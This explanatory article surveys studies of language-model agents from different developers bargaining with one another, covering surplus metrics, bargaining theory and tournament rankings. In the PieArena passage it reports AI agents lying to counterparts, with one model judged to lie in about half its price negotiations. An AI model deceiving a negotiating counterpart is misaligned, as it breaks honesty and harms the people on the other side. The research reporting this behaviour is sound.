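# How language models from different developers bargain with each other

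## How is a negotiation between two language models set up and scored?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A language model becomes an agent when other software passes it information, receives a message or command in reply, and carries out any command. Firms have begun to use agents to bargain. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) gives the example of the retailer Walmart, which uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate minor purchasing contracts with thousands of suppliers. When the other side also uses an agent, two language models bargain with each other, and they may well come from different developers. Each acts for a principal, the person or firm that takes the gain or bears the loss.

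Most experiments on negotiation between language models use the simplest trade, with one buyer, one seller and one item. Economists have studied this case since the middle of the twentieth century, so researchers can compare the models' behavior with existing theory. The result is also easy to record, since it is just whether the two sides reached a deal and at what price.

### What each side receives

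Before the first message, the experimenters write each agent a prompt, a set of instructions in ordinary language. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) gave Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra a short prompt with a role (such as selling an item), a goal (such as getting the highest possible price) and a reservation price, which is the least a seller will accept or the most a buyer will pay. Each side normally knows only its own reservation price. Deng and colleagues had to repeat that this limit was absolute, because in earlier trials the agents had sometimes treated it as a target and compromised on it.

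In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues built a fuller version for a tournament among five models. The seller posts a listing price, the buyer answers, and the two take turns for at most ten rounds. In each turn, the agent first writes reasoning that the other side never sees, then issues up to three commands, such as making an offer, sending a message or looking up past market prices. Either side may walk away, in which case both get nothing.

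Prompts also differ in how much advice they contain. Bergemann and colleagues told every agent to open aggressively, to make smaller and smaller concessions and to leave when leaving was better. Liang and Xu disclosed the payoff formulas and the rules but recommended no strategy. The first design therefore measures how well each model follows the same advice, while the second comes closer to measuring how a model bargains without advice. Results still depend on the prompt in both designs, and Liang and Xu warn that theirs describe behavior under one common set of instructions.

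The reservation prices usually come from a random draw. For an item that had sold for between $100 and $200, Bergemann and colleagues' procedure would give the seller a minimum between $60 and $90 and the buyer a maximum between $40 and $210. About a third of such draws leave no price that is acceptable to both sides, and the agents have to find that out by talking.

### Surplus, shares and deal rates

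Suppose the seller's minimum is $60 and the buyer's maximum is $100. The prices from $60 to $100 form the bargaining range, which many papers call the zone of possible agreement, or ZOPA. The surplus is the width of that range, $40, and it is the total gain that a deal creates. If the two agree on $85, the seller gains $25 and the buyer $15. Each side's surplus share is its gain divided by the surplus:

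- seller: (85 − 60) / 40 = 62.5%
- buyer: (100 − 85) / 40 = 37.5%

The price moves money from one side to the other and leaves the $40 unchanged.

Shares of the surplus are more informative than prices because the range between the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum can be very narrow. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), these limits are $225,000 and $235,000, so a $1,000 change is less than half a percent of the price but a tenth of the surplus. Some papers report the split in another form. Deng and colleagues subtract one half from the seller's share, so the $85 deal would score +0.125. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) subtracts the buyer's gain from the seller's, which gives $10 for the same deal. Zero means an equal split on both scales.

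A price outside the bargaining range makes a losing deal, one that leaves a side worse off than no deal would have. At $55 the seller in the example loses $5, and at $105 the buyer does. Papers call such agreements individually irrational. In a no-gains case, the seller's minimum is above the buyer's maximum, so every deal is a losing deal for at least one side. If the seller needs $100 and the buyer can pay only $60, for example, a price of $85 leaves the seller $15 worse off and the buyer $25 worse off. The right outcome in such a case is no deal. Researchers need no-gains cases to distinguish a good bargainer from a model that simply agrees to things.

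The deal rate is the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement. A high rate is good when a surplus exists, but neither the deal rate nor the share of the surplus is enough to judge a negotiator by itself. Because a failed negotiation earns nothing, multiplying the deal rate by the average share in completed deals gives the average share over all negotiations. A seller who takes 60% of the surplus in 8 negotiations out of 10, and gets nothing in the other 2, captures 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of what was available. A seller who takes 50% and reaches a deal every time does better.

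*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports all three figures for thirteen models, each bargaining against the same programmed counterpart. The selection below covers the cases where a surplus existed.

| Bargainer | Deal rate | Share when a deal closed | Share of all available surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% |
| GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% |
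| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro (ByteDance) | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI, 2024) | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% |
| Fixed rule, no language model | 99.9% | 38.7% | 38.7% |

GLM-5.1 bargained hardest but finished just behind Claude Opus 4.6 because it lost more deals, though the gap is too small for their order to mean much. Doubao had the highest deal rate of any model in the test but one of the lowest totals. The fixed rule in the last row concedes 30% of its remaining room with each offer, whatever the other side does. It earned twice as much as GPT-4o-mini.

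Averages of shares give a cheap item the same weight as an expensive one. Deng and colleagues also added up the gains in money. Their agents closed 91.8% of the deals that had something to gain and realized 92.7% of the total possible gain, so the deals they missed offered slightly smaller gains on average than the ones they made.

Some experiments also lower the score for delay by multiplying each side's gain by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, for every round of delay. A higher factor means more patience. If the $85 deal closes in the third round, two rounds late, a buyer with a factor of 0.9 counts the $15 gain as 0.9 × 0.9 × $15 = $12.15. A seller with a factor of 0.4 counts the $25 gain as 0.4 × 0.4 × $25 = $4.

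### What would rational bargainers do?

Judging a 62.5% share requires a benchmark, and the simplest comes from *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950). Nash assumed two highly rational people with equal bargaining skill and full knowledge of each other's preferences, and showed that, under a few further conditions, the only solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains. In the example, that product is (100 − p) × (p − 60), which peaks at a price of $80, where it equals 20 × 20 = 400, compared with 15 × 25 = 375 at $85. When both sides measure their gains in money, the solution gives each the same profit. This equal split follows from the assumed symmetry, so a departure from it suggests that the two sides differ, perhaps in skill, role, information or patience.

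Patience is the part that Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, worked out. Two players take turns proposing a division, and each round of delay shrinks what they get by their own discount factors, dB for the buyer and dS for the seller. A rational proposer offers the other side just as much as that side could get by refusing and waiting one round. Let x be the buyer's share when the buyer proposes, and y the seller's share when the seller proposes. Then

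1 − x = dS · y and 1 − y = dB · x.

Solving the pair gives the share of a buyer who proposes first:

x = (1 − dS) / (1 − dB · dS).

With a patient buyer (0.9) and an impatient seller (0.4), the buyer's share is 0.6 / 0.64, or about 94%, and the example's price falls to $62.50. Reversing the two factors gives the buyer 0.1 / 0.64, or about 16%, at a price of $93.75. Two equally patient sides at 0.9 would give the first proposer about 53%. Rubinstein's players can bargain forever, but the experiments set a limit, often ten rounds. With factors this far apart, the limit only lowers the buyer's share from 94% to about 93%.

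The formula can also be used to infer a discount factor from observed prices. Deng and colleagues did this after telling both agents each other's limits. They got about 0.59 for agents told to be patient and 0.28 for agents told that they were busy and wanted to close quickly. These numbers describe the agents' average behavior and are not evidence that the model computed a discount factor.

Both benchmarks assume that each side knows what the item is worth to the other. Most of the experiments hide these values, which changes what even perfect bargainers can achieve. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that if the possible values of buyer and seller overlap, no bargaining procedure can guarantee a trade whenever the buyer values the item more. The proof assumes that the traders are rational, self-interested and free to refuse to take part,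 and that no outsider pays a subsidy. Each side gains by pretending to be less keen than it is, and this sometimes prevents deals that both would have wanted.

In their main example, both values can fall anywhere between $0 and $100 with equal probability. Under the best possible procedure, the two sides trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25. In one such procedure, both sides name a price at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the ask. A rational seller with a minimum of $60 asks $65, a rational buyer with a maximum of $100 bids $75, and they trade at $70. If the buyer's maximum were $80, the bid would be about $61.67 and there would be no deal, although a deal would have given them $20 to share. Over all possible pairs of values, these traders close only 56% of the deals worth making, but they realize 84% of the possible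 gains because the deals they miss are small.

A deal rate below 100% is therefore not in itself a sign of bad bargaining, and a high rate also needs careful interpretation. Deng and colleagues compare their 92.7% with 74%, a figure that later theorists derived for rational traders. That figure is a worst case, because no procedure can do better for some distributions of values, though rational traders can for others, such as the even spread in the example above. The 84% is a closer comparison, since Deng and colleagues also spread both values evenly over one range, and their agents beat that too. They say the theory is not directly comparable, because their agents are not perfectly rational and have no information about the range of the other side's values. Agents that press their advantage less than a rational trader would can lose fewer deals than the theoretical minimum for rational traders.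 The theorem also applies only when the ranges of the two sides' values overlap, which is not the case in some experiments. One scenario in *Used Car Salesbots?* draws the seller's minimum from 1.20 to 2.10 and the buyer's maximum from 2.10 to 3.00. These ranges meet only at 2.10, so a fixed price of 2.10 would suit every pair, and the theorem cannot explain a failure to agree.

### Who bargains with whom

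In self-play, two copies of the same model take the two roles. In cross-play, the buyer and the seller are different models. Self-play costs little to run and shows whether a model closes deals, how long it takes and which role comes out ahead. It cannot show which of two models is stronger, because whatever the model wins as seller, its copy loses as buyer, so its average share over the two roles is 50% however well it bargains.

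In the April 2026 tournament of Bergemann and colleagues, copies of DeepSeek-V3-0324 in self-play split the surplus almost evenly, with 48.5% going to the buyer. When OpenAI's o3 played both sides, the buyer got only 32.3%. Yet across all opponents, o3 took a larger share as buyer than any other model in the tournament. Its buyer did badly in self-play because it faced o3 as seller. Liang and Xu similarly distinguish self-play, which shows how the surplus divides when both sides have the same habits, from cross-play, which shows whose habits win when they differ.

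In cross-play, a model's result can reflect its role as well as its skill. Suppose model A sells to model B and keeps 62.5%. A may be the better bargainer, or the rules may favor sellers, who name the first price. If B then sells to A and keeps 55%, A gets 45% as buyer and averages 53.75% over the two roles, a much smaller lead than the first result suggested. A round robin corrects for roles across a whole field by having every model meet every other in both roles. Five models make 25 pairings, including self-play. Bergemann and colleagues ran all 25 on the same 600 items, 200 of which were no-gains cases, for 15,000 negotiations in total. A model's average still depends on which opponents were in the field.

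Zhang and colleagues argue that if the opponent is another language model, one cannot tell whether a bad result reflects the tested model's weakness or the opponent's behavior in that negotiation. Their opponent is a program that sets its offers by fixed formulas with some random variation, and a language model (GPT-5.2) only puts those offers into words. Every tested model faces the same 1,800 situations. This design is better for finding out why a given agent fails, but it doesn't show what happens when models from two developers bargain with each other, because there the opponent's behavior is part of what one wants to know.

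### When does a price count as an offer?

All of these scores require an agreed price, which ordinary conversation does not always produce. For example, a seller might write that similar items sold for $85 last month and that $90 might be possible with pickup today. The first number describes the market and the second is a conditional hint, so if the buyer replies that this sounds fair, it is unclear whether they have a deal, and at which price. A tournament has thousands of such cases, too many for a person to judge individually.

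Bergemann and colleagues avoid the problem by separating talk from action. One command makes an offer, another accepts or rejects it, and a third sends a non-binding message. The agents can still flatter, bluff or plead, and software can compute every share and concession from the commands alone. Deng and colleagues go further and restrict messages to a few fixed forms, such as an offer with a price or an acceptance. Such schemes leave anything outside the price field out of the score. In Bergemann and colleagues' setup, for example, agents can attach bonuses to an offer, but the formula for their gains includes only the price.

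The other remedy is to let the agents talk and have a second model extract the terms afterwards. Liang and Xu used a mixed format in which a separate field recorded whether an agent accepted, and GPT-4o-mini then extracted the final quantity and payment from the whole conversation. To check the results, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6, from a different developer, reread 300 of the negotiations. The two models agreed every time on whether there was a deal and disagreed on the payment in only one of 276 deals, where a bargaining agent had entered a price per unit in the field for the total. Such errors are rare but can be very large. If a contract for 40 units at $45 each is recorded as paying $45 in total instead of $1,800, the seller appears to take a large loss. A search of the full data found four such cases, and correcting them changed the overall surplus shares by at most 0.2 percentage points.

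Extraction therefore looks accurate enough for averages, at least where agents also fill in structured fields. Separate offer commands are safer for counting losing deals, which may be a fraction of a percent of the total, because a single misread price can add a false loss to the count.

Removing the conversation would avoid the ambiguity, but it changes the bargaining. *LLM Rationalis?* covers both negotiation in natural language and negotiation through alternating offers only. When Liang and Xu reran their main experiment with numbers alone, the agreement rate fell from 98.9% to 96.4%, and the average length of a negotiation rose from 2.98 to 3.15 rounds.

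## Which models win when every model haggles with every other?

The tournament run by Bergemann and colleagues included five models released in the first half of 2025 by three developers: o3 and GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, and DeepSeek-V3-0324 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The models bargained over consumer products from a catalog of 2,332 listings, which the researchers took from the classified-ads site Craigslist and from Amazon price histories. Every pairing bargained over the same 600 listings, and for 400 of these a trade could benefit both sides. The figures below cover only those 400, so each model's result in each role is based on 2,000 negotiations against five opponents, including a copy of itself.

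| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller | Deal rate as buyer | Deal rate as seller | Share of all available surplus, both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% | 98.0% | 95.6% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% | 96.7% | 91.7% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% | 94.0% | 95.2% | 43.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 35.1% | 49.6% | 94.4% | 92.1% | 39.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% | 86.4% | 94.9% | 37.9% |

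The last column averages each model's scores as buyer and seller, counting failed negotiations as zero. The average across models is about 47%, because roughly 6% of negotiations failed and the two sides' shares added up to 100% in the rest. Only o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat that average, and they came first and second in both roles. The other three ranked differently as buyers and sellers. DeepSeek was third as a buyer and last as a seller. Flash tied with GPT-4.1 for third as a seller but came last as a buyer, a weakness that a tournament testing only selling would have missed.

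### Results for each pairing

The next table shows the buyer's share in completed deals, with buyers in rows and sellers in columns. The seller gets the rest.

| Buyer | from o3 | from Gemini 2.5 Pro | from GPT-4.1 | from Gemini 2.5 Flash | from DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 32.3% | 33.4% | 55.5% | 53.0% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.8% | 36.6% | 49.9% | 50.6% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.6% | 23.4% | 38.9% | 41.2% | 47.1% |
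| DeepSeek | 22.5% | 26.5% | 40.4% | 37.3% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.6% | 16.8% | 26.8% | 29.8% | 36.5% |

The buyer's share of the surplus was highest when o3 bought from DeepSeek (61.8%) and lowest when Flash bought from o3 (11.6%). On an item with a surplus of $40, the first buyer would gain about $25 and the second less than $5. Bergemann and colleagues infer from this 50-point gap that the choice of model matters as much as the role. The gap overstates the effect of one choice, because both the buyer and the seller differ between the two cases, but changing one model at a time supports the same conclusion. Replacing Flash with o3 as the buyer raises the buyer's average share by 23 points, and replacing DeepSeek with o3 as the seller raises the seller's by 27 points. Both effects are close to the 26-point difference between the roles, since sellers as a group kept 63% and buyers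 37%.

When the two roles are averaged, o3 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by only 52% to 48%, but took 68% to 71% from each of the other three models. Gemini 2.5 Pro took 63% to 67% from the same three. DeepSeek and Flash were level with each other. There was no cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

If each model has one fixed strength as a buyer and another as a seller, adding the two reproduces all 25 shares to within about four percentage points. The largest error is for o3 buying from Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the predicted share is 37% and o3 got 33.4%. Models did about as well against their own copies as this sum predicts, so there is no sign that a model bargains more gently with itself.

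An uneven split in self-play, shown on the diagonal, can come from a strong seller or a weak buyer, and only cross-play can show which. Bergemann and colleagues take the uneven split between o3's copies as evidence that its strategy amplifies an advantage that sellers already have. But Flash's copies split the surplus even more unevenly, with the buyer getting 29.8%, and Flash was no better than average as a seller. Its split was uneven because Flash buys badly.

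### Why did the model with the largest share also close the most deals?

Although o3 was the hardest bargainer, it did not lose the most deals, partly because of the rules. Any price inside the bargaining range leaves both sides better off than no deal, so an extreme demand does harm only if the other side leaves or time runs out before the demand comes down. As a seller, o3 opened far higher than the others but then lowered its price fast enough to close deals. Delay carried no penalty in this tournament, and o3's negotiations ended after six or seven rounds on average, well short of the limit of ten, so opening high did little harm. It might do more harm with a limit of four rounds, or with a discount factor that shrinks the gain in every round.

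The trade-off between getting a good price and closing the deal still appears with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which conceded more slowly than any other seller, kept 72.6% of the surplus and had the lowest deal rate among sellers. As a buyer, Flash conceded fastest, which should make deals easy, but it closed the fewest and had the shortest negotiations. It closed 91.5% of its negotiations with o3, the most demanding seller, but only 83.3% with DeepSeek, the mildest, so demanding sellers were not the main reason it lost deals. Bergemann and colleagues link its low deal rate to walking away too soon.

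The differences in deal rate at the top are small. As a seller, o3 led GPT-4.1 by 0.4 percentage points, or about eight deals in 2,000, which is too small a lead to be meaningful. As a buyer, it led Gemini 2.5 Pro by about 26 deals. The tournament gives good evidence that o3 didn't lose deals by bargaining hard, but much weaker evidence that it gained any that way.

Bergemann and colleagues describe successful selling as price discrimination, which means charging each customer close to the most that customer will pay. A seller who starts high and comes down in steps learns the price at which each buyer stops resisting. Selling this way, o3 kept 88.4% of the surplus when it sold to Flash and 67.7% when it sold to its own copy. But both buyers had the same limits on the same items, so the items were worth the same to each. o3 kept more when selling to Flash because Flash resisted less, and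 how much a buyer resists depends on the model its principal chose.

### Cheap and expensive items

Averages over 400 items could hide a model that does well only on expensive ones, so Bergemann and colleagues sorted the negotiations into five equal groups by the trader's own reservation price. As a buyer, o3 kept between 43.8% and 49.9% of the surplus in every group, and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept between 41.6% and 47.6%. Flash rose from 16.7% in the lowest group to 29.5% in the highest, and GPT-4.1 from 26.1% to 36.9%. Deal rates were also steadier with o3 as the buyer, at 97% to 99%, than with Flash, where they ranged from 80% in the second-lowest group to 90% in the highest.

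The proposed explanation is that mistakes matter less when the bargaining range is wide. A buyer who overpays by $5 loses half of a $10 surplus but only a twentieth of a $100 surplus. On this account, strong models scale their offers to the item's value, so they take a similar fraction of the surplus whether the item costs $20 or $2,000.

The data support this only in part. DeepSeek's share as a buyer varied by 6.4 points across the groups, hardly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 6.0, although DeepSeek kept about ten points less. GPT-4.1 was the steadiest seller but had a middling share, so a model can evidently be consistent without doing especially well. The grouping also combines cheap items with expensive ones for which the buyer's limit was randomly drawn low. A low draw leaves a narrow range at any price level, so Flash may struggle more with narrow ranges than with cheap goods.

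### Does the first move explain the sellers' advantage?

Every negotiation in the tournament began with the seller's listing price, so the seller always moved first. Bergemann and colleagues attribute the sellers' 63% to moving first, which lets sellers set an anchor, an opening offer that pulls the final price towards itself. Other experiments make this explanation less certain.

In the 2024 experiments of Deng and colleagues, the seller also made the first offer. When two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra were told to be patient and didn't know each other's limits, the final price was on average within 8.7% of the surplus from the midpoint, and the seller had no strong advantage. When both sides knew both limits, the seller had a clear advantage, keeping about 63% of the surplus if the agents were patient and 78% if they were in a hurry. This fits Rubinstein's theory, in which moving first helps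 because the other side dislikes waiting. In the tournament, waiting carried no penalty and the limits were hidden, so that theory gives little reason to expect a large first-mover advantage.

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, separated speaking order from role. They had thirteen models negotiate with one another in three scenarios, one of which was haggling over a single price between a homeowner and a contractor. Each pairing used both speaking orders. The researchers then estimated a skill score for every model from the formula

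expected share of A = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = skill of A − skill of B + effect of speaking order + effect of role.

If A and B are equally skilled and nothing else favors either, z is 0 and each gets 50%. The estimated effect of speaking first in the price scenario was −0.158, which lowers the first speaker's share to about 46%. The effect of role was larger, at 0.477, which gives one of the two roles about 62% between equally skilled models. In this scenario, then, the role's advantage didn't come from speaking first. The comparison with the tournament is imperfect because the first speaker here could begin with a greeting or a question, whereas the tournament's sellers had to name a price.

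The way the tournament drew its reservation prices may also have helped the sellers. Both sides could look up the highest and lowest past prices of the item, and the seller's minimum was always at least 10% below the lowest. For example, an item might have sold for between $100 and $200 in the past, with the seller's minimum at $75 and the buyer's maximum at $140. An equal split would be $107.50, close to the bottom of the past price range. A price of $120 would also look low compared with past prices, but it would give the seller $45 of the $65 surplus, or 69%. For this item, no possible draw puts the equal split above $150, the middle of the past range. Agents that treat past prices as a guide to a fair price would therefore give most of the surplus to the seller, whoever spoke first. The tournament results are not enough to determine how much of the 63% this accounts for. DeepSeek got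 even results as a seller, however, so the advantage is not automatic.

The ranking might also differ under a bare prompt. The winning style is largely the one that the shared prompt recommended, and that prompt also required every agent to calculate its own gain before each decision.

### How much of the possible gain do the models realize?

The models usually reached a deal when both sides could gain from one, however they split the gains. Across the 25 pairings, an average of 93.9% of such negotiations ended in agreement, ranging from 83.0% for Flash buying from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 99.3% for o3 buying from itself.

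A much older model had already come close to this. Deng and colleagues gave the buyer and seller every combination of price limits from $1,000 to $1,900 in steps of $100, and ran ten conversations for each. In 450 of the 1,000 conversations, the buyer valued the item more than the seller did, and about 92% of those ended in a deal. They achieved nearly 93% of the possible gains, a figure that Deng and colleagues loosely compare with a theoretical upper limit of about 74%.

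The experiment had only one model bargaining with itself, so it cannot rank models, but it does show how a deal can fail even when both sides would gain. In one conversation, the seller's minimum was $1,000 and the buyer's maximum was $1,100. The buyer offered $1,050, the midpoint. The seller asked for $1,200, and the buyer ended the conversation. Neither agent broke an instruction. Each knew only its own limit, and the seller misjudged how much higher the buyer could go.

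Only about 5% of the conversations where no gains were possible ended in a deal, so the high deal rate was not simply due to a habit of agreeing. But a deal rate above 90% is no longer very informative about a model, as Zhang and colleagues' results with newer agents also showed.

### Do other rankings agree?

The price scenario of Zhu and colleagues comes closest to the tournament in form, but with newer models. They include GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Gemini 3 Pro from Google, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, and several Grok models from xAI. With no additional software, GPT-5 was clearly first, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 lagged behind. GPT-5 also closed 96.1% of its negotiations over all three scenarios, the second-highest rate of any model. Much like o3, it won a large share and closed deals reliably. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the second-lowest deal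 rate, at 84.3%.

This ranking rests on 936 price negotiations, six for each ordered pair of models, whereas the tournament had 10,000 in which a gain was possible. The ranking also changed when the researchers gave the agents software that tracked the negotiation and planned the next step. GPT-5 stayed strong but its lead shrank, Grok 4 rose from fifth to third, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high rose from eighth to sixth. Firms rarely deploy a model without such software, so the ranking without it may not match what users encounter.

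Bluffing seems to have had little effect on the result. In the price scenario, where claims about costs or rival quotes are hard to check, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a lie rate of 50.4%, as scored by a judging model, yet it finished near the bottom. Across all three scenarios, lying to a counterpart that did not lie was associated with a share only about three percentage points larger. Zhu and colleagues also had business students who had just finished a negotiation course sell a property to GPT-5. Over 68 sessions, GPT-5 kept an average of 60.3% of the surplus, and the students kept the rest.

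PACT, a benchmark by the developer Lech Mazur, uses a different game. A buyer and a seller meet for 20 rounds, and in each round they can exchange messages before the buyer submits a bid and the seller an ask. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at the midpoint. Suppose the seller's minimum is $60 and the buyer's maximum is $100. If the seller asks $70 and the buyer bids $90, they trade at $80. The buyer could pay only $71 by lowering the bid to $72, but a bid of $68 would lose that round's trade.

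Failing to reach a deal matters less when bargaining is repeated. In the tournament, a failed negotiation lost the whole surplus, while in PACT a missed trade loses one round out of twenty and may persuade the other side to give way in later rounds. A generous bid costs the buyer more, because the seller can remember it and hold out for the same price again. PACT therefore rewards learning about an opponent and building a reputation for firmness much more than a single sale does. GPT-5.5 ranked first in May 2026 after thousands of games, according to *GPT5.5 Tops Negotiation Benchmark PACT* (Blockchain.News, 2026), which cites a post by Wharton professor Ethan Mollick.

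An OpenAI model led all three contests between language models: o3 in the tournament, GPT-5 in the homeowner scenario and GPT-5.5 in PACT. This agreement is weaker than it looks, partly because the tournament had no model from Anthropic or xAI and shared only GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with the field of Zhu and colleagues. GPT-4.1, also from OpenAI, finished well below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the tournament. Claude Opus 4.6 narrowly came first against the programmed opponent of Zhang and colleagues. That result does not contradict the low place of Claude Sonnet 4.5, since the model, opponent and rules were all different, but it makes it unsafe to assume that a rank on one benchmark will hold on another.

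Newer contests may not settle how the models rank either. The IAB Workshop's *The GLEE Competition* (2026), which ran in August 2026 in connection with the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, covered bargaining, negotiation and persuasion. It ranked each participant's account by its best agent and showed the organizers' own language models only as reference points. An entrant could win with better instructions or software around the same model, so a high rank reflects the whole agent, not just the model.

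## Does the developer or the model's capability decide who gets more?

In the tournament, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first and second, but the other model from each developer finished well behind, so the developer was a poor predictor of how well a model bargained. In their July 2026 study, Liang and Xu argue nearly the opposite, that a model's capability governs how much surplus a negotiation creates, while its developer better predicts who gets that surplus. If so, a firm that pays for a stronger model cannot count on better terms from a supplier that uses another developer's model. Their data show large differences between developers, but not that these outweigh capability.

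### A contract with a quantity and a payment

Liang and Xu tested nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba, which makes Qwen. They classed each developer's models as flagship, mid-tier and baseline. The models negotiated a supply contract that set a quantity and a total payment. The seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and the buyer is a retailer who resells it for $60. Demand is either high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. The buyer knows which, while the seller knows only that both are equally likely.

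Suppose demand is high and the buyer orders 80 units. Demand will sometimes fall short of 80, so the buyer can expect to sell about 76 units and take in $4,561. The units cost $2,400 to make, which leaves a surplus of $2,161, the largest that any order can produce. If the buyer pays the seller $3,400, the seller gets $1,000, or 46% of the surplus, and the buyer gets the other 54%. An order of only 60 units would create a surplus of $1,795, or 17% less. Two agents can therefore both benefit from a deal and still miss part of the possible gain, which cannot happen in the sale of a single item. Efficiency is the surplus the agents realize divided by the largest possible surplus, and a failed negotiation counts as zero.

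The private information also gives the buyer a reason to bluff. A buyer with high demand can pose as one with low demand, order 40 units on terms meant for a weak market, and sell almost all of them. Liang and Xu use a perfect Bayesian equilibrium as their benchmark, in which each side plays the best reply to the other's strategy and updates its beliefs rationally after every offer. Qi Feng, Guoming Lai and Lauren Lu worked out this equilibrium in 2015 for when the seller proposes first, and Liang and Xu derived a version for when the buyer does. In equilibrium the two sides always agree by the second round, after 1.25 rounds on average.

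Each pair of models bargained 240 times, covering both levels of demand, both speaking orders and four combinations of discount factors, which both agents knew. Of the 9,840 negotiations in total, 2,160 were between two copies of the same model, 1,440 were between flagships of different developers, and 480 were between two different OpenAI models. The other 5,760 tested variations, such as a higher retail price.

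### Do more capable models create more surplus?

In the 2,160 self-play negotiations, the models reached a deal 98.9% of the time and realized 95.4% of the possible surplus. They needed 2.98 rounds on average, more than twice as many as in equilibrium.

| Model | Developer | Tier | Efficiency | Buyer's share in self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | Flagship | 98.2% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | OpenAI | Mid-tier | 94.0% | 41.9% |
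| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI | Baseline | 84.6% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | Flagship | 99.8% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | Mid-tier | 99.1% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | Baseline | 98.7% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | Flagship | 98.7% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | Mid-tier | 96.1% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Alibaba | Baseline | 89.8% | 52.7% |

Efficiency averaged 98.9% for the flagships, 96.4% for the mid-tier models and 91.0% for the baseline models. Most of the lost efficiency came from deals for the wrong quantity. For example, buyers with high demand ordered an average of 74 units instead of 80. Failed negotiations accounted for about a quarter of the lost efficiency, and losing deals accounted for an eighth.

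Liang and Xu conclude that capability is the main influence on efficiency, because tier accounts for about two thirds of the variation that their analysis explains. But the analysis explains only 7% of the variation, and developer is not among its four factors (demand, speaking order, patience and tier). The developers differ almost as much as the tiers do. Google's three models averaged 99.2% efficiency, Alibaba's 94.9% and OpenAI's 92.3%, and Google's baseline model did as well as the other two developers' flagships.

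The higher tiers also lose their advantage once delay counts. After multiplying the gains by the discount factors in the prompts, Liang and Xu find that the agents realize 66.2% of the surplus, compared with 96.4% in equilibrium, and that the three tiers finish within three points of one another. The flagships took the most rounds, and Qwen3-Max, the slowest of them, fell to 50.8%. Liang and Xu treat these figures as a stress test, because two agents can exchange offers in seconds. But the agents were prompted to maximize their discounted gains, and by that measure the flagships did no better than the baseline models.

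### What self-play shows about the three developers

The buyer's share in self-play averaged 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. In every tier, buyers did worst with OpenAI's model and best with Alibaba's, which is the study's best evidence that the developer affects the split. The tiers differed less, averaging 61% for the flagships, 53% for the mid-tier models and 46% for the baseline models.

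The buyer's share, however, varies much more among Alibaba's models (39 points) than among Google's (10) or OpenAI's (4). Qwen2.5-14B, at 53%, is closer to Gemini 3 Pro than to either of the other Qwen models. Liang and Xu also tested a smaller Qwen3 model, with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). As a buyer, it got 63%, close to the 67% for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-Max is the exception at 91%, and without it Alibaba's average would be 60%.

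Individual deals varied far more than these averages. Among self-play deals that left neither side worse off, demand, speaking order, patience and tier together explain only 15% of the variation in the buyer's share, and patience alone accounts for 90% of that. This analysis also omits the developer. The published averages imply that the developer would explain roughly 13% of the variation among all self-play deals, compared with about 3% for tier, so it predicts the split better than tier does, though most of the variation has other sources.

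But self-play cannot rank the models. The seller who keeps only 9%, or about $131 per deal, against Qwen3-Max is also Qwen3-Max.

### The flagships against each other

Liang and Xu paired the three flagships with one another to find out which model wins. All 1,440 negotiations ended in a deal. The table shows the buyer's average share, with buyers in rows and sellers in columns. The diagonal repeats the self-play results.

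| Buyer | from GPT-5.2 | from Gemini 3 Pro | from Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.3% | 53.9% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59.1% | 61.2% | 91.4% |

Self-play results, read as a measure of each model's strength, do not predict the results of the six pairings between different models. In self-play, Qwen3-Max gets 91.4% of the surplus as the buyer and GPT-5.2 gets 62.1% as the seller. They cannot both repeat this when they meet, because the two shares add up to more than 150%. Qwen3-Max got 59.1% when it bought from GPT-5.2. With the roles reversed, the self-play shares add up to less than half of the surplus, and GPT-5.2 got 66.4% as the buyer, far more than it got from its own copy.

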